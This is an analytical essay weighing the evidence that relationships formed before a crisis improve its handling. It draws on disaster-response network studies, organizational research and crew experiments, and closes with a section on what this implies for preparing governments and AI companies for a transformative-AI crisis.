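# Do Relationships Formed Before a Crisis Improve How It Is Handled? The Evidence, and What It Implies for Preparing for Transformative AI

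## What a pre-existing tie is, and what would show that it mattered

People who prepare for crises often advise one another to build relationships beforehand, saying that an emergency leaves no time for it. They mean both friendships between officials and working contacts between organizations. They usually argue that people who already know each other will call sooner, explain less and agree faster. Researchers have tested parts of this advice in experiments, surveys of disaster responders and statistical studies of how neighborhoods recover. Other parts rest mostly on the recollections of people who lived through a crisis. Writers on AI policy now give governments and AI companies the same advice.

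Emergency managers commonly advise forming relationships before a crisis. One veteran, quoted in Governing's *Forming Relationships Before They're Needed*, warned against starting "when you're standing in the rubble". *A Whole Community Approach to Emergency Management* (2011), from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), tells managers that relationships already present in daily life can serve them during and after a disaster. In IBTS's *Tips for Emergency Managers*, an official from Cleveland County, Oklahoma, promises an "expedited response" to leaders who get to know the key decision makers early. The scholar Aldrich gives similar advice in *The Importance of Social Capital in Building Community Resilience*, a chapter based on disasters in Thailand, Japan and New Zealand, which argues that communities must build their ties before a crisis hits.

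Government Executive's *Social Capital* (2005), written after Hurricane Katrina, uses two imaginary phone calls to argue for building relationships before a crisis. In the first, the caller says, "This is Frank, buddy, I need a hand." In the second, he introduces himself as Frank Jordan, San Francisco's police chief, admits that the two have never met, and asks for help anyway. According to the article, work would go much faster after the first call. The caller holds the same office in both, so the only difference is whether the two people already know each other. Real crises almost never allow this comparison, which is the main reason the advice is hard to test.

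### Ties, brokers and social capital

*Taking Stock of Networks and Organizations* (Brass, Galaskiewicz and colleagues, 2004), a review of research on networks in and between organizations, defines a network as a set of nodes and the ties between them. The nodes can be people, work units or whole organizations. A tie is a relationship through which information, help or trust can pass. It is a pre-existing tie if it formed before the crisis in which it is used, as when a county's emergency manager and the head of the local hospital have run drills together and have each other's phone numbers before a flood. It is an emergent tie if it forms during the crisis, as when the manager first meets the owner of a trucking company on the second day of the flood and the two start moving supplies together.

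Swapping business cards hardly counts as forming a pre-existing tie. *What can you bring to the table during a hazard event?*, a conference abstract by an oil spill specialist, makes that point from experience, crediting progress in the field to having the different groups meet and learn about each other.

Ties differ in strength. Two fire chiefs who have covered for each other for ten years have a strong tie, with frequent contact, long acquaintance and mutual trust. A weak tie links acquaintances who are seldom in contact and often move in different circles. The sociologist Mark Granovetter argued in *The Strength of Weak Ties* that a person's acquaintances are less likely to know one another than close friends are, so they tend to bring news the friends do not have. Daniel Aldrich, a political scientist who studies disaster recovery, had such a tie in 2005. He recalls in Heinberg's interview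 *Social capital and community resilience* (2026) that six weeks after his family moved to New Orleans, a neighbor who understood the Gulf Coast warned them to leave ahead of Katrina.

A broker connects groups that have no other link. An engineer who once worked for the coast guard and now works for an oil company may be the only person both organizations would think to phone. Brass and colleagues point out that this position lets the broker control what passes between the two groups, or even play them off against each other.

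Social capital is the wider term. It means the resources that people can draw on because of their ties, their norms of reciprocity and their trust, and the literature on disasters divides it by whom the ties connect:

- Bonding capital lies in ties within a group, such as family, close friends and like-minded neighbors. For one flood survivor in West Virginia, a neighbor was a person in whose house you could help yourself to coffee without asking.
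- Bridging capital lies in ties between groups. Parents of different ethnic backgrounds who meet through a parent-teacher association have some.
- Linking capital lies in ties between citizens and those in authority, as when a resident can get a city councilor to return a call.

Researchers can't map every friendship in a city, so they count things they expect to go with social ties. Aldrich, Page-Tan and Fraser (2018), in *A Janus-Faced Resource*, suggest low crime and many religious and civic organizations as signs of bonding capital, and voter turnout and advocacy organizations as signs of bridging capital. For linking capital, they suggest support for the majority party and frequent visits by local officials. These are loose proxies, since turnout and low crime also go with income and education, which help people through disasters in other ways.

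### Three claims inside the advice

The advice to build relationships first contains three separate claims. The use claim is that people in a crisis turn to the ties they already have. The speed claim is that these ties help people make contact or reach agreement sooner than they otherwise would. The outcome claim is that, as a result, fewer people die, losses are smaller or recovery is faster.

People can use a pre-existing tie without saving any time. Suppose a mayor who needs supplies phones an old friend at a federal agency. The friend has no say over the supplies and passes the mayor on to a duty desk that any stranger could have called, so the mayor loses ten minutes by calling the friend first.

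Ties can also get people what they want while making the wider result worse. After Katrina, FEMA needed sites for trailers to house people who had lost their homes. Residents broadly agreed that the trailers helped recovery but did not want them nearby. According to Aldrich and colleagues, neighborhoods with more social capital used their ties to officials to keep the trailers out, which slowed recovery across New Orleans while administrators looked for other sites. The same ties improved recovery in Lakeview, a well-off neighborhood that kept the trailers out. So we can't judge the outcome claim without specifying whose outcome it refers to. The most serious example is Tokyo after the 1923 earthquake. Aldrich told Heinberg that tight neighborhood solidarity there sped up rebuilding but also fed mob violence against Korean residents.

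Closer connections don't guarantee better help either. During the 2011 floods in Thailand, agencies, charities and firms in urban and suburban areas were more closely connected to one another than those in rural areas, but they delivered worse aid. Aldrich and colleagues attribute the better rural aid to stronger bridging ties, which improved coordination. If that is right, a planner who only counted ties would have misjudged which areas would deliver better aid.

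### What could be measured

The natural measure for the use claim is the share of working ties that predate the crisis, where working ties are the contacts through which an organization got information or help. This share is easy to misread because it also depends on how many contacts the organization had to begin with. In an invented example, a county agency might need any of 100 organizations in a flood and knows 10 of them beforehand. It ends up working with 8 of those 10 (80 percent) and 12 of the 90 strangers (13 percent). The agency relied heavily on its old contacts, but only 40 percent of its working ties predate the flood, which could be misread as evidence against building ties early. If it had instead known 90 of the 100 organizations, and worked with 18 of those and 2 of the 10 strangers, the share would be 90 percent, even though it turned to old contacts and strangers at the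 same rate, 20 percent. Researchers therefore can't determine whether an agency favored its old contacts by surveying only the ties it used. They also need to ask about the ties it had but did not use.

Testing whether earlier ties speed up a response requires measuring two times, both starting at the alarm. Time to first contact ends when the two parties speak, and time to agreement ends when they settle what to do. Quick contact doesn't guarantee quick agreement, since an old friend may pick up at once and then bargain for three days. Both times also have to be compared with those of parties who had no earlier tie. Aldrich describes a New Orleans neighborhood that needed 500 signatures to push the utility to restore power after Katrina, and collected more than 1,000 in a day. Nobody knows how long a neighborhood of strangers would have taken, so the example can't show that knowing each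 other made the neighbors faster, though it plausibly did.

Outcomes can be measured as losses (deaths, money) or as recovery. After the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, researchers in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu could measure the percentage of new and rebuilt homes in each village and how long families stayed in shelters. Aldrich and colleagues report that villages with both bonding and linking capital did better on housing than villages with bonding capital alone. In Kobe, after the 1995 earthquake, researchers could compare how much of its population each neighborhood regained. Outcomes like these matter most to the people affected, but they are also the furthest removed from the phone call, which leaves the most room for other causes to influence them.

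### What else could explain a good result

A confounder is a factor that produces both the tie and the outcome, so the tie looks like the cause. Four confounders recur in crises, as does a fifth rival explanation that works differently.

Holding a central office is the most obvious. A finance minister knows other finance ministers because of the job, and the job would put them on the same call in a crisis whether or not they knew each other socially. Brass and colleagues cite research in which higher-ranking people were also more central in both friendship and work networks, and are not surprised that informal networks "shadow" the formal hierarchy. In the story of the two phone calls, both Franks are police chiefs, but in real data the well-connected caller is usually also the more senior one.

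Competence is harder to observe. The same review reports that people at the center of networks perform better in complex jobs and that supervisors rate them higher in a variety of jobs. Good contacts may make people effective, but people may also attract contacts because they are already competent, and that competence could then explain why they handle a crisis well.

Shared interests create both ties and agreement. Two governments that want the same thing will tend to have cordial diplomats and short negotiations. Similar people also seek each other out, and people who interact grow more similar, so when two agencies are friendly and agree quickly, an observer cannot easily tell whether the friendship or the agreement came first.

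Wealth does the same at the level of neighborhoods. Lakeview had strong local ties, and its residents also had contacts outside the flooded region who sped their evacuation and return. But it also had higher incomes, house prices and levels of education than many other parts of New Orleans, and people with money can pay for a hotel room and a contractor whether or not they have contacts elsewhere. Wealth cannot be the whole explanation, since Mano, a working-class part of Kobe, had built bridging and linking ties through campaigns against pollution and regained much more of its population than nearby Mikura. That is only one pair of neighborhoods, though, and the statistical studies of disaster recovery have to account for wealth directly.

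The fifth explanation is that formal channels would have worked anyway. This is not strictly a confounder, because the tie may really have carried the message. But the tie made no difference if an official route could have carried the same message just as fast. Formal preparation can also be a text drafted in advance. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, gives the example of an amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. American-led drafters had it ready years before governments agreed to it in 2016, which made the agreement faster.

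Accounts of crises often don't separate the effect of prepared documents from the effect of relationships. In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, the blogger gabsherm argues that proposals already written, relationships already built and people already trusted decide almost everything in the laws that Congress passes after a crisis. The post presents this as a hypothesis to test. One of its examples is the 2022 US law on reporting cyber incidents, which drew heavily on recommendations that a commission had published nine months before the SolarWinds hack became public. This is good evidence for having a draft ready. The blogger adds that the law came out of relationships inside government, but we can't tell from this example what those relationships contributed beyond the draft.

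### Which kinds of evidence exclude these explanations

The table ranks the kinds of evidence on earlier ties, from the best at excluding rival explanations to the worst.

| Design | What it excludes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments that assign ties at random | Office, competence, shared interests and wealth, on average | Whether volunteers behave like officials in an emergency |
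| Ties measured before the crisis, results measured after it | Faulty memory of who knew whom | Whatever made the ties form in the first place |
| Statistical studies of many places | The factors in the model, such as wealth, damage and aid | Factors nobody measured, and whether the stand-ins capture ties |
| Surveys of responders after the event | Dependence on one person's story | Memory, office and competence |
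| Archives, tapes and logs from the time | Later embellishment, and errors about sequence | What would have happened without the tie |
| Interviews, testimony and official inquiries | Some false claims, where witnesses contradict each other | Hindsight, and the witness's own stake |
| Memoirs | Very little | Nearly everything |

Random assignment ranks first because chance decides who knows whom, so able or senior people are not systematically more likely to have ties. Measuring ties before a crisis is much weaker evidence. It shows that the ties came first, but people who had ties before a flood may still differ in other ways from people who had none.

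The ranking covers only how well each design rules out rival explanations, and a lower-ranked design is better in some other respects. A phone log shows to the minute how long it took to make first contact, which no survey conducted months later can do. An archive may also show whether the official channel was open at the time, which helps establish whether a personal tie was needed.

Memoirs rank last because their writers know how things ended and choose which relationships to mention. Historians writing long afterwards face a similar temptation. An article from NDU Press (2017), the publisher of the US National Defense University, calls the warm relationship between Admiral Porter and Generals Grant and Sherman the "cornerstone" of the Vicksburg campaign in the American Civil War. It may have been, but we can't know how the campaign would have gone if the commanders had disliked each other.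 The same passage says that the Pacific campaigns of the Second World War improved steadily as the leaders learned the business of war and came to trust each other. That trust grew during the fighting, which suggests that emergent ties can sometimes be enough.

### Why the advice has returned with AI

Transformative AI means AI able to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Its approach has revived the old advice to form relationships before a crisis, mainly because time may be short. gabsherm expects AI to go from seeming fairly limited to being able to do large-scale harm in a matter of years, whereas advocates on other issues can lose a vote and regroup over several elections. An article in Lawfare warns that leaders who do nothing now may have to act under intense time pressure and without shared trust.

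*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), gives the fullest statement of the case for building ties before an AI crisis. They think that rivalry between the United States and China has stalled talks on global rules, and that a crisis may restart them. They want governments to prepare by building diplomatic back channels (private routes for messages that bypass the usual offices) and networks between technical experts. They also want trusted emergency contacts between companies and governments, because companies hold most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail. In the past crises they examine, however, they credit existing institutions, technical expertise and monitoring infrastructure. Those can outlast any particular friendship, and the case studies do not test whether personal ties add anything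 to them.

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) take a formal approach, arguing that states need to know well in advance who will act and with what authority, resources and expertise. In a pilot, they rated government capabilities against a library of AI crisis scenarios. Mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the decision rules they tried. When they counted only capabilities that would stop the chain of events, mobilizing institutions qualified in 4 percent of scenarios, and containing the deployment of an AI system in 32 percent. They rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and treat the ranking as tentative. Even so, the gap is a reason for caution about claiming that pre-existing ties improve outcomes, because coordination can help in almost every crisis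 and still seldom decide how it ends.

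## Theory and experiments on strong ties, weak ties and brokers

Suppose an engineer at a water utility finds signs of contamination at two in the morning and needs the hospital's laboratory to test samples. Knowing the laboratory's night supervisor could save the engineer time. The supervisor is more likely to answer if she recognizes the engineer's name, and more likely to believe an odd story if she knows the engineer's judgment. She may accept the engineer's promise and start the tests, leaving the forms for the morning. If someone else has to approve the tests, the engineer may already know who that is.

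Suppose a stranger needs 20 minutes to find the right person, 15 to convince her and 60 to get the request authorized, while a friend needs 10 minutes for everything. If the tests take six hours, the friend has results after 6 hours 10 minutes and the stranger after 7 hours 35, so the tie cuts the wait by almost a fifth. If the utility and the hospital had signed an agreement the year before authorizing such requests, the stranger would need only 35 minutes to get the tests started, and the friendship would save 25 minutes instead of 85. On these invented numbers, most of the friendship's benefit comes from avoiding the wait for authorization, which an agreement can also eliminate.

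Research on companies gives some support to each step, though it mostly covers ordinary times rather than crises. Krackhardt and Hanson (1993), in *Informal Networks*, observed that employees can use their personal networks to bypass formal procedures and meet tight deadlines, but also to block plans they dislike. *Social Capital and Value Creation* linked trust and social contact between a firm's units to more sharing of resources. As for knowing who can decide, Brass and colleagues cite a finding that people who understand the office network more accurately are seen by coworkers as more influential.

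Time pressure may change which ties help. Parker and colleagues argue that when people have time, they can get advice from another unit if the two units have a habit of trading it, because each side knows where to look and how good the advice is. When time is short, the units also need to be connected by the formal flow of work, because they have to coordinate at once. On this account, the engineer's friendship would help most in an emergency if the utility already sent its routine samples to that laboratory.

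### Weak ties carry the news

Granovetter's argument that links between circles tend to be weak starts with people who share a close friend. If Ana is close to both Ben and Carla, Ben and Carla will probably meet, because both spend much of their time with Ana, and they will probably get on, because close friends tend to be alike. Granovetter exaggerates this into a rule that two people with a close friend in common always know each other at least slightly.

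Suppose the tie between Ana and Ben is a bridge, meaning the only path between her circle and his. If that tie is strong and Ana has another close friend, Carla, then by the rule Carla knows Ben. News can then travel from Ana to Carla to Ben, so the tie between Ana and Ben isn't the only path. So a strong tie can be a bridge only if neither person has another close friend, which is rare outside very small groups. Almost every bridge must therefore be a weak tie, although most weak ties are not bridges.

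The rule is only a tendency, but evidence supports it. Granovetter cites an analysis of 651 small networks. In 90 percent of them, triangles with two mutual friendships and one missing link were rarer than chance would produce. Noah Friedkin later tested the theory directly and found considerable support for the idea that weak ties hold separate groups together.

The theory predicts that a crisis warning will reach more people, sooner, through acquaintances than through close friends. If a person tells five close friends and each of them tells five more, the second round could reach 25 new people, but many of the 25 will have heard already because close friends share friends. If the first five were acquaintances from different circles, fewer people would hear the warning twice. Granovetter notes that almost everyone hears a rumor eventually if people keep repeating it, so the advantage of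 weak ties is that more people hear it in a given time. He also suggests that, in a disaster, even ties he would normally count as absent, such as a nodding acquaintance with a neighbor, may be worth distinguishing from no tie at all. That is encouraging for planners with little time, since introducing people takes much less time than building friendships.

People who hear a warning may not act on it, however. Granovetter describes a study of new public health programs in which well-connected officials were the first to adopt programs that looked safe, while marginal officials were the first to adopt those that looked risky. The study's explanation was that well-connected officials had more of a reputation to protect. An early warning of an unfamiliar danger is more like a risky program than a safe one, so the people best placed to spread it may be slow to endorse it publicly.

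### Strong ties get people to act

David Krackhardt, who studies networks inside organizations, replied to Granovetter in his essay *The Strength of Strong Ties*. He argued that change and uncertainty call for strong ties, because people who feel threatened want to deal with someone they trust. On this view, the laboratory supervisor can learn about the contamination from an acquaintance, but she will clear her machines for a friend. His case was an attempt to unionize a firm, which failed partly because the union did not understand which employees were close to each other.

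Several studies in Brass and colleagues' review fit this view. Companies forming alliances were more likely to choose old partners when the deal was riskier. Large firms facing more uncertain markets also turned to firms they already had ties with, and so did Chinese firms in the uncertain early years of economic reform. These findings support the claim that people under pressure turn to the ties they have, but they don't show that old partners served the firms better. Companies also choose partners over weeks or months, whereas the laboratory supervisor has only minutes to decide.

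How strong a tie needs to be also depends on what has to pass between the two sides. In their review, Brass and colleagues report that weak ties between business units were enough to pass on simple knowledge, while complex knowledge moved more easily through strong ties. In China, job seekers got good jobs more effectively through strong ties, and the reviewers suggest that strong ties are needed when helping demands a lot from the giver. A warning not to drink the water is simple and takes little effort to pass on, so an acquaintance will do. Redesigning a city's water supply overnight with another agency is complicated and demands a lot from both, so a strong tie should help more.

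### Closed networks and brokers

The sociologist James Coleman studied what happens when a person's contacts all know one another, which he called closure. In a closed network, word gets around about anyone who breaks a promise, and the others can punish the offender together. This could make it safe to give help before the paperwork is done. If the utility later refuses to pay for the tests, the hospital's director can complain to the fire chief and the mayor, who both deal with the utility every week. Some evidence from firms supports this, since two companies that both worked with a third were more likely to start working with each other. In a crisis, closure should lead to faster promises and fewer broken ones, provided that everyone expects to go on dealing with one another afterward. It offers less protection if the crisis may put one of them out of business.

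Ronald Burt, another sociologist, saw an opportunity in the gaps that Coleman wanted closed. He called a missing link between two of a person's contacts a structural hole. The person who connects them, the broker, hears different news from each side. Brass and colleagues report that established male managers whose networks had many structural holes were promoted earlier, although the same strategy did not always help women and new managers. Applied to a crisis, Burt's theory predicts that an agency with a good broker will find unusual help quickly. It also implies that if everything between two groups passes through one person, both groups have to wait when that person is unavailable or is deciding what to tell them.

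Early promotion benefits the broker, but a crisis planner cares about the group. The best arrangement for a group seems to depend on the problem. According to *Team Network and Performance*, teams do best on simple tasks when one person sits at the center, and on complex tasks when members talk to one another directly. Both results come from problems with a known set of solutions. Early in a crisis, people often don't yet know what the possible solutions are, and nobody knows which arrangement works best in that situation.

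Brian Uzzi, who studied ties between firms, warned that networks can become too closed. Businesses that deal only with trusted partners, an arrangement he called overembeddedness, may miss better offers elsewhere. Research reviewed by Brass and colleagues shows signs of this. Personal attachments between companies and their auditors made the companies less likely to change auditor, even when their needs had changed. In a crisis, an overembedded official would call a friend who has no spare pumps before calling a stranger who has plenty. Members of a closed group may also persuade each other of the same mistake, which psychologists call groupthink.

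These theories are more compatible than they seem, because they concern different tasks. Weak ties and brokers should help most in finding out what is happening and who has the pumps, while strong ties and closure should help most in getting someone to send them. One study in the same review supports having both, since teams finished projects sooner when their members had many ties with one another and the team also had a wide range of outside contacts. The projects were ordinary ones, but the study did measure speed, which most research on networks doesn't.

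### Friendships across departments: the 1988 simulation

Krackhardt and Stern (1988) tested this kind of theory experimentally. They argued that organizations handle crises better when friendships run between departments rather than within them. A crisis forces departments to cooperate just when each is tempted to protect itself, and a friend in the other department makes cooperation easier. They also argued that friendships will concentrate within departments unless someone deliberately arranges otherwise, because people tend to befriend those who work near them and resemble them.

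The experiment was a simulation in which the researchers could place student friends in the same unit of an organization or spread them across units before a crisis. Over six trials, they found significant support for the prediction that organizations with friendships across units would respond better. Brass and colleagues summarize the result as showing that friendships across groups provided coordination. *Organizational Crises* (2010), a later chapter by Martin Kilduff and Krackhardt, makes the same comparison between a network designed from theory and one that forms naturally. They conclude that networks left to form on their own will be less than ideal for the organization, and sometimes harmful.

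This is unusually good evidence in one respect, because deciding where friends work breaks the link between friendship and rank that confounds most studies of real organizations. The friendships also predated the crisis. But the experiment compared two ways of placing friends, so it can't show how an organization of strangers would have done. It therefore supports making friends in other departments more than making friends in general.

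Six trials are also very few. If both kinds of organization were equally likely to win each trial, a given kind would win all six 1 time in 64. It would win at least five 7 times in 64, or 11 percent of the time, which most researchers would not accept as ruling out luck. A test that uses the size of each gap can do better than counting wins, but it is still based on only six trials. The researchers also tested only one of the four propositions they had derived from their theory.

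Outside the laboratory, the evidence on friendships between groups is mixed. One study of 20 organizations found less conflict where a larger share of friendships crossed group lines. Another found no link between such friendships and how much conflict people perceived, but people did perceive more conflict where members of different groups avoided each other. Brass and colleagues suspect that bad relationships matter more than good ones. If they are right, a planner might gain more by settling one feud between two agencies than by arranging several lunches to encourage friendships.

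### The E-I index

Krackhardt and Stern also proposed a simple measure of how far a network reaches across groups. *Krackhardt's EI-index*, an online guide, gives the formula:

(E − I) / (E + I)

E is the number of external ties, which link people in different groups, and I is the number of internal ties, which link people in the same group. The index runs from −1, when every tie is internal, to +1, when every tie is external. An organization with 12 external and 8 internal ties scores (12 − 8) / (12 + 8) = +0.2.

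Whether that score shows a preference for outside ties depends on the size of the groups. Suppose the organization has 20 people in four departments of five. Of the 190 possible pairs, 40 are within a department and 150 are between departments. If people formed ties at random, the index would average (150 − 40) / 190, or about +0.58, so a score of +0.2 would mean that people favored their own department quite strongly. If the same 20 people worked in two departments of ten, 90 pairs would be internal and 100 external. The random average would then be about +0.05, and a score of +0.2 would mean that people somewhat favored ties outside their department.

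*The E-I index uncovered* (2025), a workshop paper, warns that researchers often misinterpret statistical tests of the index and offers a formula for the score expected by chance, given the group sizes and the number of ties. An official who wants to know whether agencies are isolated from one another needs to compare the raw score with that expected score. The index also gives a close friendship and a single meeting equal weight, unless the researcher sets a threshold for what counts as a tie.

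### Restaurant managers during COVID-19

*Leadership in a Crisis* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) studied a chain of barbecue restaurants in China whose business collapsed in February 2020, when staff had to switch quickly from serving tables to selling takeout. The final sample included 111 managers, one per restaurant, and a total of 3,014 other employees. In May 2020, employees looked through a list of their coworkers and reported how often they had talked to each one before the pandemic. In June, they did the same for the period since the outbreak.

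The researchers wanted to know whether managers should act as brokers. They scored each manager by the share of their contacts who were not redundant, meaning contacts who had few links with one another. A high score means that cooks and waiters communicate mainly through the manager. The average score rose only from 0.64 before the pandemic to 0.66 during it, but a quarter of the managers' scores fell by more than 0.06 and another quarter rose by more than 0.09.

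In restaurants where managers became less of a go-between, employees talked to one another more, and messages passed between them in fewer steps. These employees also gave their restaurants higher marks for adapting to the crisis, and restaurants with higher marks regained customers faster and cut staff costs per customer more. Li and colleagues conclude that managers should connect their staff to one another rather than control the flow of information.

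The effect on business was small. A one standard deviation increase in the manager's brokerage was associated with 0.34 standard deviations less communication among staff. A one standard deviation increase in that communication was associated with 0.28 standard deviations more adaptation, and the same increase in adaptation with 0.28 standard deviations more customer growth. Multiplied together, these figures imply that a one standard deviation increase in brokerage lowers customer growth by only about 0.03 standard deviations through staff communication and adaptation. The whole model explained 7.8 percent of the variation in customer growth between restaurants and 9.2 percent of the variation in staff costs.

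The order of events is also uncertain. The same employees reported on communication and adaptation in June, while the researchers measured recovery from February to August. Early recovery may have given staff more to talk about. When the researchers kept only restaurants with higher response rates, the link between dense communication and adaptation was no longer statistically significant, but the link between shorter communication paths and adaptation held.

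Li and colleagues studied how managers changed their role during the crisis, but their data also cover communication before the pandemic, which strongly predicted communication during it (standardized coefficient 0.75). So staff largely carried their old habits into the crisis, as the use claim would predict. Restaurants where people had talked more beforehand also rated themselves as adapting better (correlation 0.40). But earlier communication had almost no correlation with customer growth (0.07) or the change in staff costs (−0.03), so in this chain the old ties brought no visible benefit to the business. All the restaurants shared the same head office, policies and brand, which may have left little for ties to add.

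### Teams that have worked together before

Airlines often pair pilots who have never met, which makes their crews useful for studying whether familiarity helps. The most cited evidence comes from a simulator study of fatigue done for NASA, *Crew factors in flight operations. Part 3*. Twenty volunteer airline crews flew a realistic simulated trip that included an unexpected mechanical fault. Half came to the simulator within three hours of finishing a demanding three-day run of short flights, and the other half came after at least three days off.

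The crews who came straight from work were more tired, as expected, but an expert observer rated their flying significantly better overall. They also talked to each other more. The usual explanation is that they had learned to work as a pair over three days of flying together, but recent practice could also have improved their flying, even if they had changed partners every day. The experiment compared tired crews with rested ones, so it can't separate practice from familiarity. To do that, researchers would need to take equally tired pilots and pair some of them with strangers.

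Accident records raise a different problem. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the United States, reviewed accidents from 1978 through 1990 in *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994). According to an NTSB letter about the study, investigators recorded many things, including whether the captain and first officer were on their first day or first flight together. Advocates of keeping crews together cite the accidents that happened on such first days.

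The number of those accidents means little without the base rate, the share of all flights that crews make on their first day together, and a file of accidents alone doesn't include it. Suppose 40 percent of accidents happened on a first day. If 40 percent of all flights are also first-day flights, new crews are no more dangerous than others. If only 10 percent are, a first-day flight is six times as likely to end in an accident as any other flight. Even a higher accident rate on first days might not be due to the crews being new, for example if airlines put together new pairs at short notice when bad weather has upset the schedule.

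Following one person through several teams partly separates the effect of familiarity from the effect of skill. A surgeon who operates at three hospitals brings the same training to each, so differences in results between the hospitals can't come from the surgeon's general skill. They could still come from better nurses, better equipment or healthier patients at one of the hospitals. It would therefore be most useful to compare the surgeon's results at the same hospital over time, as the surgeon and the team there get to know each other.

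### From teammates to rivals

In each of these cases, familiarity only had to help people who already wanted to cooperate. Two pilots in a cockpit both want to land safely, the students in the simulation belonged to the same organization as the friends they had to cooperate with, and the cooks and waiters had the same employer. Officials of rival governments, or executives of competing companies, must also judge whether a warning is a trick. A long acquaintance may convince an official that the caller is honest, but it can't show that the caller's superiors told him the truth or that they will keep the promise he makes.

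The closest evidence to this situation in Brass and colleagues' review comes from a study of buyers and suppliers of electrical equipment, who need each other but disagree about price. The study measured trust in the individual on the other side separately from trust in the other company. Where buyers trusted the supplier company, negotiation costs were lower, there was less conflict and the supplier performed better, whether or not the individuals trusted each other. Brass and colleagues conclude that personal trust may start a relationship between organizations, but that the relationship's success depends on trust in the organization.

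People also leave their jobs, but when top executives left companies that bought advertising, it had little effect on whether the companies kept their agencies. Changes in the market mattered more. For governments and companies preparing for a crisis, this favors getting to know several people on the other side and giving the other side reasons to trust whoever they end up dealing with.

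## Surveys of responder networks after 9/11, Hurricane Katrina and large wildfires

Responders to a disaster mostly want the same result, so they have less reason than rival governments to suspect one another of deception. But they may work for hundreds of separate organizations, many of which have never dealt with each other, and they have only hours or days to find the partners they need. Researchers have mapped who worked with whom after several disasters. A few have also asked responders which partners they knew before the disaster, and these surveys test the use claim most directly.

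### How researchers reconstruct a response network

No agency keeps a full list of who helped in a disaster, so researchers often start from documents. Emergency agencies issue situation reports, regular bulletins on the damage, the remaining hazards and the work under way. Researchers list every organization the reports mention and record a tie wherever a report describes two of them working together. They can do the same with news stories, but Butts, Acton and Marcum, in *Interorganizational Collaboration in the Hurricane Katrina Response*, prefer situation reports because responders write them for colleagues in the field, who need accurate detail. Reporters may rely on second-hand accounts, though they may also notice small private groups that officials overlook.

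Documents like these rarely say whether two organizations knew each other before the disaster. To find out, researchers usually give responders a list of names and ask whom they worked with during the disaster and whom they had worked with earlier. People recognize names more easily than they recall them, but they may still misremember when a relationship began. Asking before the disaster would be better, but nobody knows where the next one will strike. Faas, Velez and colleagues addressed this by surveying local leaders near fire-prone forests in four US states and then waiting for fires to occur, as they explain in *Methodological considerations in pre- and post-emergency network identification and data collection*.

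Researchers can also compare the network that formed with the one in the emergency plan. *What Have We Learned since September 11, 2001?* (Hu, Knox and Kapucu, 2014) does this for the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, which killed three people and wounded 264. Hu, Knox and Kapucu attributed the timely response to years of planning, frequent contact between organizations through training and exercises, and an integrated communication system. Because Boston had all three, we can't tell from this case how much the contact added to the planning and the communication system.

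An organization missing from the plan may still have worked with other responders before the disaster. A church, for example, may have run a shelter with the fire department for years without appearing in any official document. Two agencies that the plan pairs together may also never have met. Disaster researchers call the whole network that forms after a disaster "emergent", even though some of its ties may be old, so their counts of unplanned participants don't show how many ties were new.

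### The World Trade Center

Louise Comfort and Naim Kapucu, who study emergency management, used FEMA situation reports and press accounts to reconstruct the response to the September 11, 2001, attacks in New York. They identified 456 organizations, according to Faas and colleagues. Kathleen Tierney, a sociologist who had worked on the same network with Joseph Trainor, later led a larger project that also drew on interviews with officials. *Emergent Multi-Organizational Networks in Disaster Response*, by Tierney, Bevc and colleagues, reports 717 organizations and more than 6,000 ties over 12 days. The second count is 57 percent higher, so the apparent size of a response depends heavily on which sources researchers use and what they count.

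Tierney and colleagues found that many organizations with no official disaster duties took part in the response. They don't give a percentage, but they describe the official agencies as only the "tip of the iceberg" in a large disaster. Responders gathered in hotels, churches and college buildings, mostly near the site, and organizations close to the attacks were more likely to form ties. Proximity makes it harder to credit earlier relationships for these ties, because neighboring organizations are more likely both to know each other already and to be brought together by a nearby attack.

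In *Emergent Coordinators in the World Trade Center Disaster*, Petrescu-Prahova and Butts (2008) used radio communications from the response to identify people who did a lot of coordinating. The great majority held no formal coordinating position, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Emergent Coordination in the World Trade Center Disaster*. People who did hold such a position were substantially more likely than others to end up coordinating, but they were a minority of the coordinators because so few people on the radio held one. This means that appointing coordinators helps, but planners should expect people they did not appoint to do most of the coordinating.

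In *Coordinated Response to Man-Made and Natural Disasters*, Kapucu (2007) gives earlier ties much more credit. The city's emergency operations center was in the World Trade Center complex and had to be evacuated, but Kapucu argues that established networks made the response effective anyway. This version of the outcome claim is plausible, since people who have lost their headquarters would naturally turn to colleagues they know how to reach. But New York also had an unusual concentration of organizations and resources close to the site, which would have helped even if few of the organizations had existing ties.

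*Strength of a City*, an essay published by the Social Science Research Council, emphasizes improvisation instead. It notes that the communities hit by Hurricane Andrew in 1992 and Seattle during the 1999 trade protests had some warning but still failed to mobilize effectively. It leaves to future research the question of why New York did better. The network studies don't answer that question, because they record which organizations worked together after the attacks, not how well they had known each other before.

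### Hurricane Katrina

Katrina struck Louisiana on August 29, 2005. Kapucu and colleagues reconstructed the response from news reports, FEMA situation reports and later government inquiries, while Comfort and Thomas Haase used local newspaper coverage. Butts and colleagues built the most detailed map of the first week's response. They collected about 4,500 documents from the websites of 63 organizations, then worked through 187 situation reports by hand, correcting errors such as misspelled names.

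Butts and colleagues found 1,577 organizations but only 857 ties between them, and 63 percent of the organizations had no recorded partner. The number active on a given day rose from 13 on August 24 to 775 on September 4, while the share working alone changed little after the first day. They suggest that organizations were weighing the benefits of collaborating against the drawbacks, and that most decided to act alone.

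Seventy-one percent of collaborative ties linked organizations with headquarters in the same one of FEMA's ten regions. The densest clusters were among organizations from the same state or field. Alabama agencies worked with other Alabama agencies, federal energy offices with other federal energy offices, and animal rescue groups with veterinary groups. The Colorado Division of Emergency Management had the most partners, 45, partly because it coordinated with other units that Colorado had sent to the Gulf Coast.

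This supports the use claim only indirectly. Agencies in the same state government had probably dealt with each other before the storm, but Butts and colleagues did not measure this. The agencies also shared a governor, a budget and a set of procedures, so they might have worked together even if the staff had never met.

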